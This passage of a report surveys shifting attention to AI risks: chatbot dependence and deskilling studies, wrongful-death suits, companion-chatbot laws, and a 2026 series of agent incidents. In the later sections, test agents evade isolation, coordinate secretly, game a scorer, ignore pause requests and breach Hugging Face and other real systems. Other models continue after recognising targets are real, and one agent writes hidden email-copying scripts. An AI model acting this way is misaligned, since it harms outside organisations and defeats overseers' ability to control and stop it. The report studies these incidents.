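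These surveys questioned people only once, so they can't establish cause and effect. "Addiction" is the researchers' term, since the two main diagnostic manuals did not recognise addiction to generative AI as of 2026. The results are consistent with the mixed evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. There is reasonable evidence that heavy use is associated with dependence, but much less that chatbots make the average user lonelier.

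### Losing skills or failing to learn them

The best evidence that working with AI can erode an existing skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

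After the centres introduced the tool, they randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without AI, but the comparison with the earlier period was observational. A change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. The tool marked suspicious tissue during the examination and was not a chatbot, so the result may not apply to someone who uses ChatGPT to write reports.

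Studies of generative AI mostly test whether people learn a new skill, rather than whether they lose an old one. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a trial by Wiles and colleagues (2024) in which almost 1,000 management consultants tried unfamiliar data science tasks. Those with AI help did the tasks better, but they were worse at answering technical questions about the new skills and at recognising the AI's limits, and they were more confident in its abilities. In a smaller experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), with 52 software engineers, the group with AI help understood the code less well, was worse at finding errors and did not save a significant amount of time. Engineers who used the AI passively did worst.

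A much-publicised study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity while people wrote essays unaided, with a search engine or with AI. Those using AI showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and had trouble recalling their own essays. This connectivity result may only mean that the task was easier, so it is poor evidence of lasting damage. Two surveys, of over 600 and over 300 people, linked reliance on AI to less critical thinking, but people who dislike demanding mental work may also rely on AI most.

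The evidence that people learn less when a chatbot does the work is stronger than the evidence that they lose skills they already had. Even the learning studies provide little evidence about effects over years.

### Suicides and delusions in court

Families have alleged much more serious harm than these studies measured. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide. His parents, Matt and Maria, took OpenAI to court in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his self-destructive thoughts. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes their case and others, including four wrongful death suits that the *New York Times* reported in November 2025.

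OpenAI denied responsibility in the Raine case and argued that any cause lay at least partly in Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. In a product liability case, misuse can mean using a product in a way its maker didn't intend, even without any wish to cause harm, and calling something misuse helps the maker shift responsibility to the user. Someone who counted misuse cases by searching court filings for the word would therefore group a teenager's suicide with cyberattacks.

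In another case, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping her medication over about 25 days. According to their complaint, the medical examiner recorded her February 2026 death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The parents claim that ChatGPT's advice led to it. Their lawyers point out that OpenAI's public rules for its models set a firm limit on reproducing copyrighted text but give less authority to the guidance on medical advice. Their argument is therefore partly about which harms the company chose to take most seriously. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* called the allegations unproven and contested, and noted that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, the day after Wan reportedly died.

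More private suits followed in October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. His family alleges that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. In two others, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that the chatbot manipulated them over several months until they developed psychosis (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was in use for about four days, so it can't account for months of harmful conversations. If the plaintiffs are right, the problem was in versions that OpenAI judged acceptable to keep.

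Not all of the lawsuits are about unintended harm. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, which would be misuse. Prosecutors had earlier dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence.

California's courts have grouped many of the private cases into one coordinated proceeding. In December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible. The courts will face the same difficulty as the researchers, because someone already in crisis may turn to a chatbot more often.

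### Eight states and the Federal Trade Commission

State governments have chosen a legal argument that depends less on explaining a particular death. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI separately, four months after Florida did. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main accusation is that the company made unfounded claims about safety while its products were harmful. To prove deception, the states can focus on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew. They describe sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as ways of building dependence, and they also allege harm to critical thinking.

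OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. In August it had introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* also reports that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that some of these protections didn't work as intended. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court had established the states' allegations.

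The states had a recent model for their suits. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety on its platforms. The attorneys general could reuse arguments about addictive design and children's data that lawyers had developed against social media companies. Nobody had comparable arguments for most other unintended effects of AI.

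The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had begun looking at companion chatbots a year earlier. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, Google's parent company and OpenAI, to provide information about chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

The agency's 2026 investigation is separate and much broader. It examines whether AI companies have treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, and will probably include harm from rogue systems, according to a person quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October (Washenko, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean the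 agency has found a violation.

### Laws for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users in danger to crisis services.

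The law gives extra protection to users operators know are minors. Operators must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Operators will have to report on their crisis referrals every year from July 2027.

SB 243 addresses crises better than gradual dependence. A draft would have restricted features that reward users unpredictably to keep them engaged, but legislators removed that part. The final law doesn't require developers to test for sycophancy or measure whether adults become dependent. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for users who mention suicide. Its reminders that the companion is not human, required every three hours, apply to users of all ages.

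Chalkidis and Søgaard doubt that reminders are enough, because addicted users can ignore them, much as smokers ignore warnings on cigarette packets. They suggest that time limits may be necessary for the most vulnerable users, and note that chatbots already limit use on free plans for financial reasons. China's rules on human-like AI services include risk assessments and limits on use as well as reminders, although Chalkidis and Søgaard found the rules' exact scope unclear. A fixed limit would also cut off heavy users who are not harmed, and the studies do not yet show where to set it.

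### Ten papers in 18,000

Chalkidis and Søgaard examined how much attention AI developers and technical researchers gave to these effects. They collected technical reports, system cards and similar documents from 2022 to 2025 for seven families of AI models: OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek. They searched for keywords such as "toxic", "cyber", "emotional" and "over-reliance", then read the passages to check that each word had the relevant meaning. They gave a company credit for discussing a risk even if it had done nothing about it.

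Discrimination and hate speech were a concern from the beginning, and weapons and cyberattacks received more attention in the last two years of the period. The documents discussed cognitive and mental health, including addiction and loss of skill, much less.

The pair then searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the main machine learning and language technology conferences. Of about 18,000 papers published there in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety. Only 10 dealt with cognitive or mental health, and none dealt with deskilling. Over all four years, they found only two on addiction, and one of those, from 2023, was about suggesting breaks to keep users engaged over the long term.

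The search probably missed relevant work, because its published keyword list doesn't contain "sycophancy", "companion" or "loneliness". Going by that list, the 2023 sycophancy paper would fall under factual accuracy, because its abstract contrasts users' beliefs with "truthful" answers. For conference papers, Chalkidis and Søgaard used narrower terms but gave only a few examples, and there were too many papers to check the results by hand. Most papers at the 2025 conferences also went to reviewers before the GPT-4o withdrawal or within weeks of it, so any response to it would mainly appear in 2026.

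The choice of conferences matters more, because much of the evidence that Chalkidis and Søgaard cite comes from elsewhere. The colonoscopy study appeared in a medical journal, the survey of friendship apps in a journal of psychology and marketing, and one of the surveys on critical thinking at a conference on human-computer interaction. They also searched FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability that welcomes social research, and found a similar pattern, with papers on false information outnumbering the rest. But a search that included psychology, medicine and human-computer interaction would find considerably more.

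These gaps do not overturn the result for technical AI research. Even if the search had missed nine out of every ten relevant papers, the true number would be 100, still only about 5% of the safety papers. The count supports the claim that the people who build and study these models pay little attention to their effects on users' minds, but not the broader claim that researchers in general have overlooked those effects.

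### Five possible causes

Chalkidis and Søgaard propose five connected reasons for the imbalance:

- companies give priority to risks that the law already covers;
- companies have a commercial interest in products that people trust, feel comfortable with and keep using;
- a violent image is easier to identify than a slow change in a person;
- researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress and publish;
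- academic research follows the agenda of an industry that has most of the money, computing power and technical talent.

They say the list rests heavily on their own perception, and they did not test it. The GPT-4o case supports two of the explanations. Users liked the sycophantic version, so the usual measure of product quality favoured releasing it. The harm was also hard to identify, since testers could only say that the model felt off.

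The legal explanation fits less neatly, because companies tested for biological weapons long before a law on frontier AI required it. But if Chalkidis and Søgaard are right, companies are likely to publish more tests for dependence now that they face companion laws and large claims for damages. A simpler reason for the small number of technical papers is that psychologists and medical researchers are better trained than computer scientists to run long studies with human participants.

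### Who raised the alarm

AI safety researchers studied sycophancy early, but most were slow to treat it as a danger to users. Even the expert reports chaired by Bengio had no section on effects on users until 2026, after lawsuits had been filed over the first deaths linked to chatbots.

Users, journalists, families and lawyers helped make chatbot dependence and sycophancy a public issue. VentureBeat (2025) credited users, AI experts and former executives with raising concerns about the GPT-4o update. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it "a big story" and wrote on 30 April that several journalists had already contacted him about it. Families and their lawyers then drew attention to the most serious alleged harms, and legislators and consumer protection officials acted under powers that had little to do with AI safety research. Psychologists and medical researchers supplied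 most of the evidence, although OpenAI contributed to one of the main studies.

The state lawsuits began with chatbots' effects on children and vulnerable users, but by October 2026 they also asked judges to rule on loss of control. The attorneys general accused OpenAI of creating agents that hacked other companies and deceived their users, and Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa made the testing of autonomous agents a separate claim. The states also want the courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

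## The agent incidents of 2026 and the return of loss of control

The agents in the state lawsuits broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 without being told to. Until then, the best-known attack by AI agents was a case of misuse. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributed it, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

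People chose the targets, but Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that humans stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as secret. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. It still counts as misuse because the people behind it wanted the break-ins. In July 2026, agents did similar things without anyone intending it.

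### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. In the test, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online. Some then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

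The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents' activity; they advise that the test need not stop |
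| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI shuts the agents out of the affected service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and get back online |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own network |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and announces its involvement |

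OpenAI therefore had signs of the behaviour about seven weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some of them and failed to act on others. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

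Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, which sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributed about 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had released.

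The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw could not be exploited in the way the test required. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 22% made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents rarely gave up, and some cheated. OpenAI's training had probably encouraged the cheating, since an earlier run had rewarded agents for similar tricks.

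OpenAI and METR described the motive a little differently. OpenAI called the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident. METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the right flags, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the flags they had.

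OpenAI also had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That figure probably overstates how effective the monitoring is, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors before making the calculation.

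The METR investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, which left out the first messages in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although the investigators said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and they had to give much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The Decoder later reported that METR had called for independent investigations of root causes, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. A full investigation of that kind could take months.

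### Other companies look for the same thing

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, the models did have internet access. As far as Anthropic could tell from the two organisations it had reached, none of the three had noticed.

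The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that its target might be real, but then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. It published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to a security company. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic saw a hopeful pattern because the newest model behaved best, but warned that three unplanned incidents weren't a controlled comparison.

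Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, according to The Korea Times, and Anthropic had disclosed a fourth by September. Hindustan Times reported that in that case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on an outside system after its attempts to abort failed.

The main case involving a Google model came from outside the company. In October, Trajectory Labs, a research firm, gave about 40 agents the impossible task of obtaining official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop. The agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian blog post relaying reporting by BleepingComputer, counts 36,411 requests to a test address in three hours. Trajectory Labs identified the model as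 Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The researchers hadn't asked for an attack, but they had set out to see how agents behave when they can neither succeed nor stop, so this case is closer to recklessness than to an unforeseeable accident.

On 18 November, OpenAI described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. OpenAI suspected that the cause was training meant to help models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. If so, a defence against misuse had produced a new kind of misalignment.

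Most public accounts of agent incidents give far less detail than those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, listed 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents caused harm their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median delay before disclosure was 70 days, and only 24% of the incidents came with a full explanation of the cause. With so little information, nobody outside the companies could reliably sort most of these cases into categories.

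### Loss of control, by-product or misconfiguration

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the Hugging Face breach as loss of control. "OpenAI lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure," he told a conference in November. OpenAI reported that agents obtained full administrator access to one of its research clusters, which supports his factual claim.

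Whether this amounts to loss of control depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. It was neither here, since OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day it detected the intrusion. The UN panel's looser definition fits better. OpenAI had tried to shut the agents out on 5 July, and they were back online three days later, which counts against the objection that it had merely failed to notice them and had not lost the ability to stop them.

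In its technical report, OpenAI called the agents' actions "unintended" and "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, similarly told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and Willison called the episode an accidental attack. The behaviour could be both a by-product and a loss of control, since "by-product" describes its cause and "loss of control" describes how well people could supervise it. OpenAI (2026) published its first announcement under the heading "Security", and five weeks later it called the same incident a "warning shot" about loss of control.

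Anthropic applied a third label, misconfiguration, to its own three incidents. It considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around a model). It contrasted them with OpenAI's case, in which the agents had broken out of an isolated environment. Misconfiguration explains how the Claude models reached real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic conceded that the distinction isn't sharp and that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went were "short of ideal behavior".

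The label affects the remedy. If the problem is a misconfigured test, engineers can close the connection and check the next test more carefully. If the problem is a by-product of training, the developer has to change what it rewards in training. OpenAI began training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. If the problem is loss of control, better tests and training may not be enough, so people who used that label were more likely to ask for slower development.

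It also affects any count of incidents. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its public incident monitor, attributes the Anthropic breaches to a malfunction caused by misconfiguration. An AI system wrote that explanation, and the OECD notes that the monitor's entries aren't its official view. A researcher who relied on the entry would count the case under unintended consequences, while one who followed Russell's usage might well count it under loss of control.

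### Calls to slow down

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 170 million views within a week. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%.

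Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay four days later. He argued that a more capable swarm with the same kind of misalignment could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months if capabilities kept accelerating without adequate safeguards. He proposed that companies keep developing models, without a moratorium, until the models approached dangerous capabilities, and then slow down or stop until the safeguards were ready. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees would check that companies did this, and democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

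Amodei described OpenAI's agents as "a fanatically devoted collective". METR's findings partly support this, since some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. But the swarm, though dangerous, was less united than Amodei suggested. According to OpenAI, agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause, some refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

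Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the idea of shared safety standards, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." On 14 July, a week before OpenAI announced its part in the breach, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to review the most powerful models, so the incident can't have prompted every proposal that summer.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it called significant cost. Anthropic halted its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records and later suspended some training. These pauses are stronger evidence of concern than the essay because they delayed products.

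### Washington, Beijing and the banks

Asked in September whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, President Trump replied, "No, I don't have any," and said he worried about losing to China. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, also report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Coxon's warnings a media operation "designed to scare the public". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry for the new fears. A former official said some people in the administration wanted to do more but were afraid of getting ahead of the president.

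Members of Congress proposed two bills. One, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the technical ability to turn their models off and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown. The other, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would pause advanced development until a regulator had set safety limits and would permanently ban systems that surpass human intelligence.

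The administration then took two modest steps. On 25 September, after Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the most advanced systems, which Axios described in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xi had warned in July that AI must not evade human control. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord also covers a committee on each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Neither step requires anyone to slow down.

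The leaders of Finland and Norway went further in a declaration that September, calling for mandatory tests before release and a legal ban on systems that fail them.

Companies that use AI agents made some of the most concrete changes. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes several large and mid-sized banks restricting what their agents can access and how long the agents can work. Bank staff had studied the Hugging Face breach and asked whether their own systems had the same weaknesses, though no bank had suffered such an incident.

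### How much attention moved

Loss of control clearly gained attention in absolute terms. Governments had left it out of their summit declarations in 2025 and early 2026, but by September it was the subject of bills, a presidential press exchange and the UN panel's first thematic brief. It is harder to establish whether its share of attention grew at the expense of misuse or unintended consequences, because nobody seems to have published a count of news stories or congressional speeches for these months that separates the three categories.

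CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 American adults conducted on 16–18 September, two months after the breach and in the middle of the alarm. Most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but misuse was still the more common fear, with even more worried that people would use AI to harm others.

The second poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Loss of control thus shared first place with job loss, a diffuse social effect. Neither report includes earlier answers to the same questions about control,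 so the polls can't show that opinion had changed.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, tracks loss-of-control incidents over time. It recorded 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, only about 8% more than the previous peak of 10.5 in March, four months before the Hugging Face breach. The series counts reported incidents, so it could rise because agents misbehave more, because more people use them, or because people have started looking for incidents. Anthropic, for example, found its July cases only because OpenAI's announcement had prompted a search.

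The evidence about Congress comes from journalists' interviews. Lawmakers and aides told Sanger and Volz that, until Coxon resigned, many members had noticed AI mainly because voters were angry about data centres. Their account is plausible, but it is only an impression.

### The sceptics' case

Some critics think the companies raising the alarm benefit from it. A warning that a model could take over the internet also advertises the model's power. It presents those giving the warning as the right people to be in charge, and it may lead to rules that suit the market leaders, presumably because small rivals would struggle to comply. Amodei's essay lends some support to this suspicion, since he also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible, which would favour American developers such as his own.

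The evidence for the breach doesn't depend on AI companies' marketing. Hugging Face, the victim, reported the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was responsible, and outside researchers obtained more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts, although they left much of the reading to AI agents. The incident also seems to have been poor advertising, since one of Reuters' sources said it made banks more reluctant to adopt the newest models. The companies' interests are a better reason to doubt their forecasts than to doubt the breach. The incidents show that agents can attack outsiders without being told to, but not that the chance of extinction is 10% or any other number. One of METR's investigators, writing on the Planned Obsolescence blog, called the breach a major warning shot and possibly the last, but stressed that this was a personal opinion.

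Other critics worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from bias, misinformation and damage to mental health. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers ranked as high as keeping control, which suggests that the public can hold both kinds of concern at once. State attorneys general also added OpenAI's rogue agents to their suits in October without dropping their claims about children and dependence. The objection is stronger for Congress, which has limited time. Both bills described above are about shutting down or pausing advanced AI, and neither, as reported, deals with bias or mental health.

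## What moves attention: the cases compared

The eight cases differ in what set off the change and in whether anyone measured it.

| Case | Trigger | Gained | Lost | Share or volume | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agendas, 2016–19 | A 2017 workshop; GPT-2 | Misuse | None shown | Volume | Inferred from three documents |
| LessWrong, 2021–23 | ChatGPT | Present-day risks, mostly misuse | Future AI acting on its own | Share: present-day risks rose from 28.5% to 39.5% of posts | Measured |
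| Summits, 2023–26 | New hosts | Diffuse social effects, in Paris | Misuse and loss of control | Share of the declarations | Inferred from wording |
| Expert reports, 2024–26 | A narrower scope in 2026 | Misuse and loss of control | Unintended consequences | Share: unintended consequences fell from 59% to 33% | Measured in pages |
| Company frameworks, 2023–26 | OpenAI's criteria in 2025; the Hugging Face breach in 2026 | Loss of control, in 2026 | Persuasion and much of loss of control, at OpenAI in 2025 | Neither: a risk is on the list or off it | Inferred from the texts |
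| Laws, 2024–26 | Redrafting of the EU code | None | Discrimination | Share: one of six mandatory risks, then none | Counted, on a very short list |
| Chatbot harms, 2025–26 | A withdrawn update; deaths and lawsuits | Effects on users | None shown | Volume | Inferred from suits, laws and inquiries |
| Agent incidents, 2026 | The Hugging Face breach | Loss of control | None shown | Volume | Inferred from bills, pauses and official texts |

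Most of the clear losses of attention happened when somebody was editing a document of limited length, such as a declaration, a report or a list of mandatory risks. In the chatbot and agent cases, attention rose after something went wrong, and no other category visibly lost any. But nobody was measuring attention to the other categories in those months, so a loss could have gone unnoticed.

Because all eight cases involve a shift or a deliberate decision, they can suggest why attention moved, but they can't show how often a new capability or an accident has no effect on attention.

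### Capabilities and sudden events

New capabilities are the obvious explanation for the change on LessWrong after ChatGPT's release, but they don't explain the change in summit declarations well. Between the Bletchley summit in 2023 and the New Delhi summit in 2026, governments stopped naming cyberattacks and biological weapons in their declarations, even though AI systems became much better at hacking and biology.

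A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that pushes an issue up the agenda. The Hugging Face breach is the clearest example. Within about two months of OpenAI's announcement, loss of control was the subject of bills in Congress and a UN brief. Focusing events can't explain why the drafters of the EU code moved discrimination to an optional list, because nothing obvious happened between December 2024 and March 2025 to make it less of a danger.

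Some dramatic events also have little effect. Anthropic reported the Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign in 2025, but governments did not name any kind of attacker in New Delhi in February 2026. Perhaps this was because hacking between states was already familiar, whereas an attack on a company by hundreds of agents acting on their own initiative was new.

### Downs's cycle

Even a successful focusing event may not hold attention for long. In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that the American public rarely stays focused on one domestic issue, even if the problem remains largely unsolved. He called this pattern the "issue-attention cycle", and Cahn summarises its five stages. First, only experts and advocates recognise the problem. Second, a crisis alarms the public, which is enthusiastic about solving it. Third, support softens as people realise what a solution would cost.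 Fourth, interest declines. Fifth, the issue enters "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

The summits' treatment of loss of control follows this sequence quite closely. Researchers had worried about the subject for years before governments took it up at Bletchley in 2023. By 2025, the hosts were more interested in investment, and the subject disappeared from the declarations. It returned in September 2026, after the breach. However, Downs was describing public attention, while the declarations record what governments could agree on. The change of hosts may explain the decline better than fading interest does.

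Chatbot dependence and the agent incidents were still in the alarm stage in late 2026, although the argument over slowing AI development was already partly about cost. It is too early to say whether attention to either will fade.

Attention to misuse doesn't follow the cycle in the company frameworks. Biological weapons and cyberattacks have stayed in them since 2023, probably because a company that has built a test and set a threshold keeps running the test regardless of press coverage. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a study of Downs's idea, found that organisations are most active on an issue during or just after the peak of public concern. Britain founded its AI institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, which fits this finding. But the institute announced its first alignment grants more than two years later, after governments had stopped mentioning loss of control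 in their joint declarations.

### Tests, incentives and mandates

Ease of testing fits the company frameworks best, because OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can measure it. A preference for testable risks can reinforce itself. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluators build benchmarks from failures they already know about, so the results reveal little about new ones. Ease of testing doesn't explain why discrimination came off the EU code's main list while loss of control, which is much harder to test for, stayed on it.

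Legal and commercial incentives help explain the chatbot case. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) considers three such incentives for safety research: protecting a company's reputation, complying with regulation and making products more useful. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had a commercial reason to give users answers they liked, and the lawsuits later gave it a legal reason to add protections. Both reasons are among the five causes Chalkidis and Søgaard proposed for the lack of research on dependence.

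Commercial incentives explain OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach less well. No law required the company to pause training, and the pause was expensive. Caution may still have been good business if banks and other customers were watching. But if commercial incentives can explain both releasing a model and holding it back, they don't predict much.

Institutional mandates help explain the shift in the expert reports. Bengio's team narrowed the scope of the 2026 edition partly because a UN panel with a broader remit was going to cover the rest. Mandates can't explain shifts on LessWrong, where nobody tells members what to write about. The British institute is a mixed case. Its security remit excluded bias, but its work on loss of control still grew.

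### Grants and company research

No funder or researcher seems to have published a breakdown of AI safety grants into misuse, loss of control and unintended consequences. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, gives totals and priorities instead. Many of the totals are estimates. The table shows the six funders that Manifund expected to give most in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stated priorities |
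|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Biological and cyber resilience, model safety, AI's impact on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Mainly advises other donors |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | AI safety capacity in Asia and Europe, and international cooperation |
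| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly existential risk |

The 13 funders in Manifund's full list gave about $570 million in 2025, and their expected total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion. The total probably rose a great deal, even though some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and Coefficient's 2026 figure may include money for catastrophic risks unrelated to AI.

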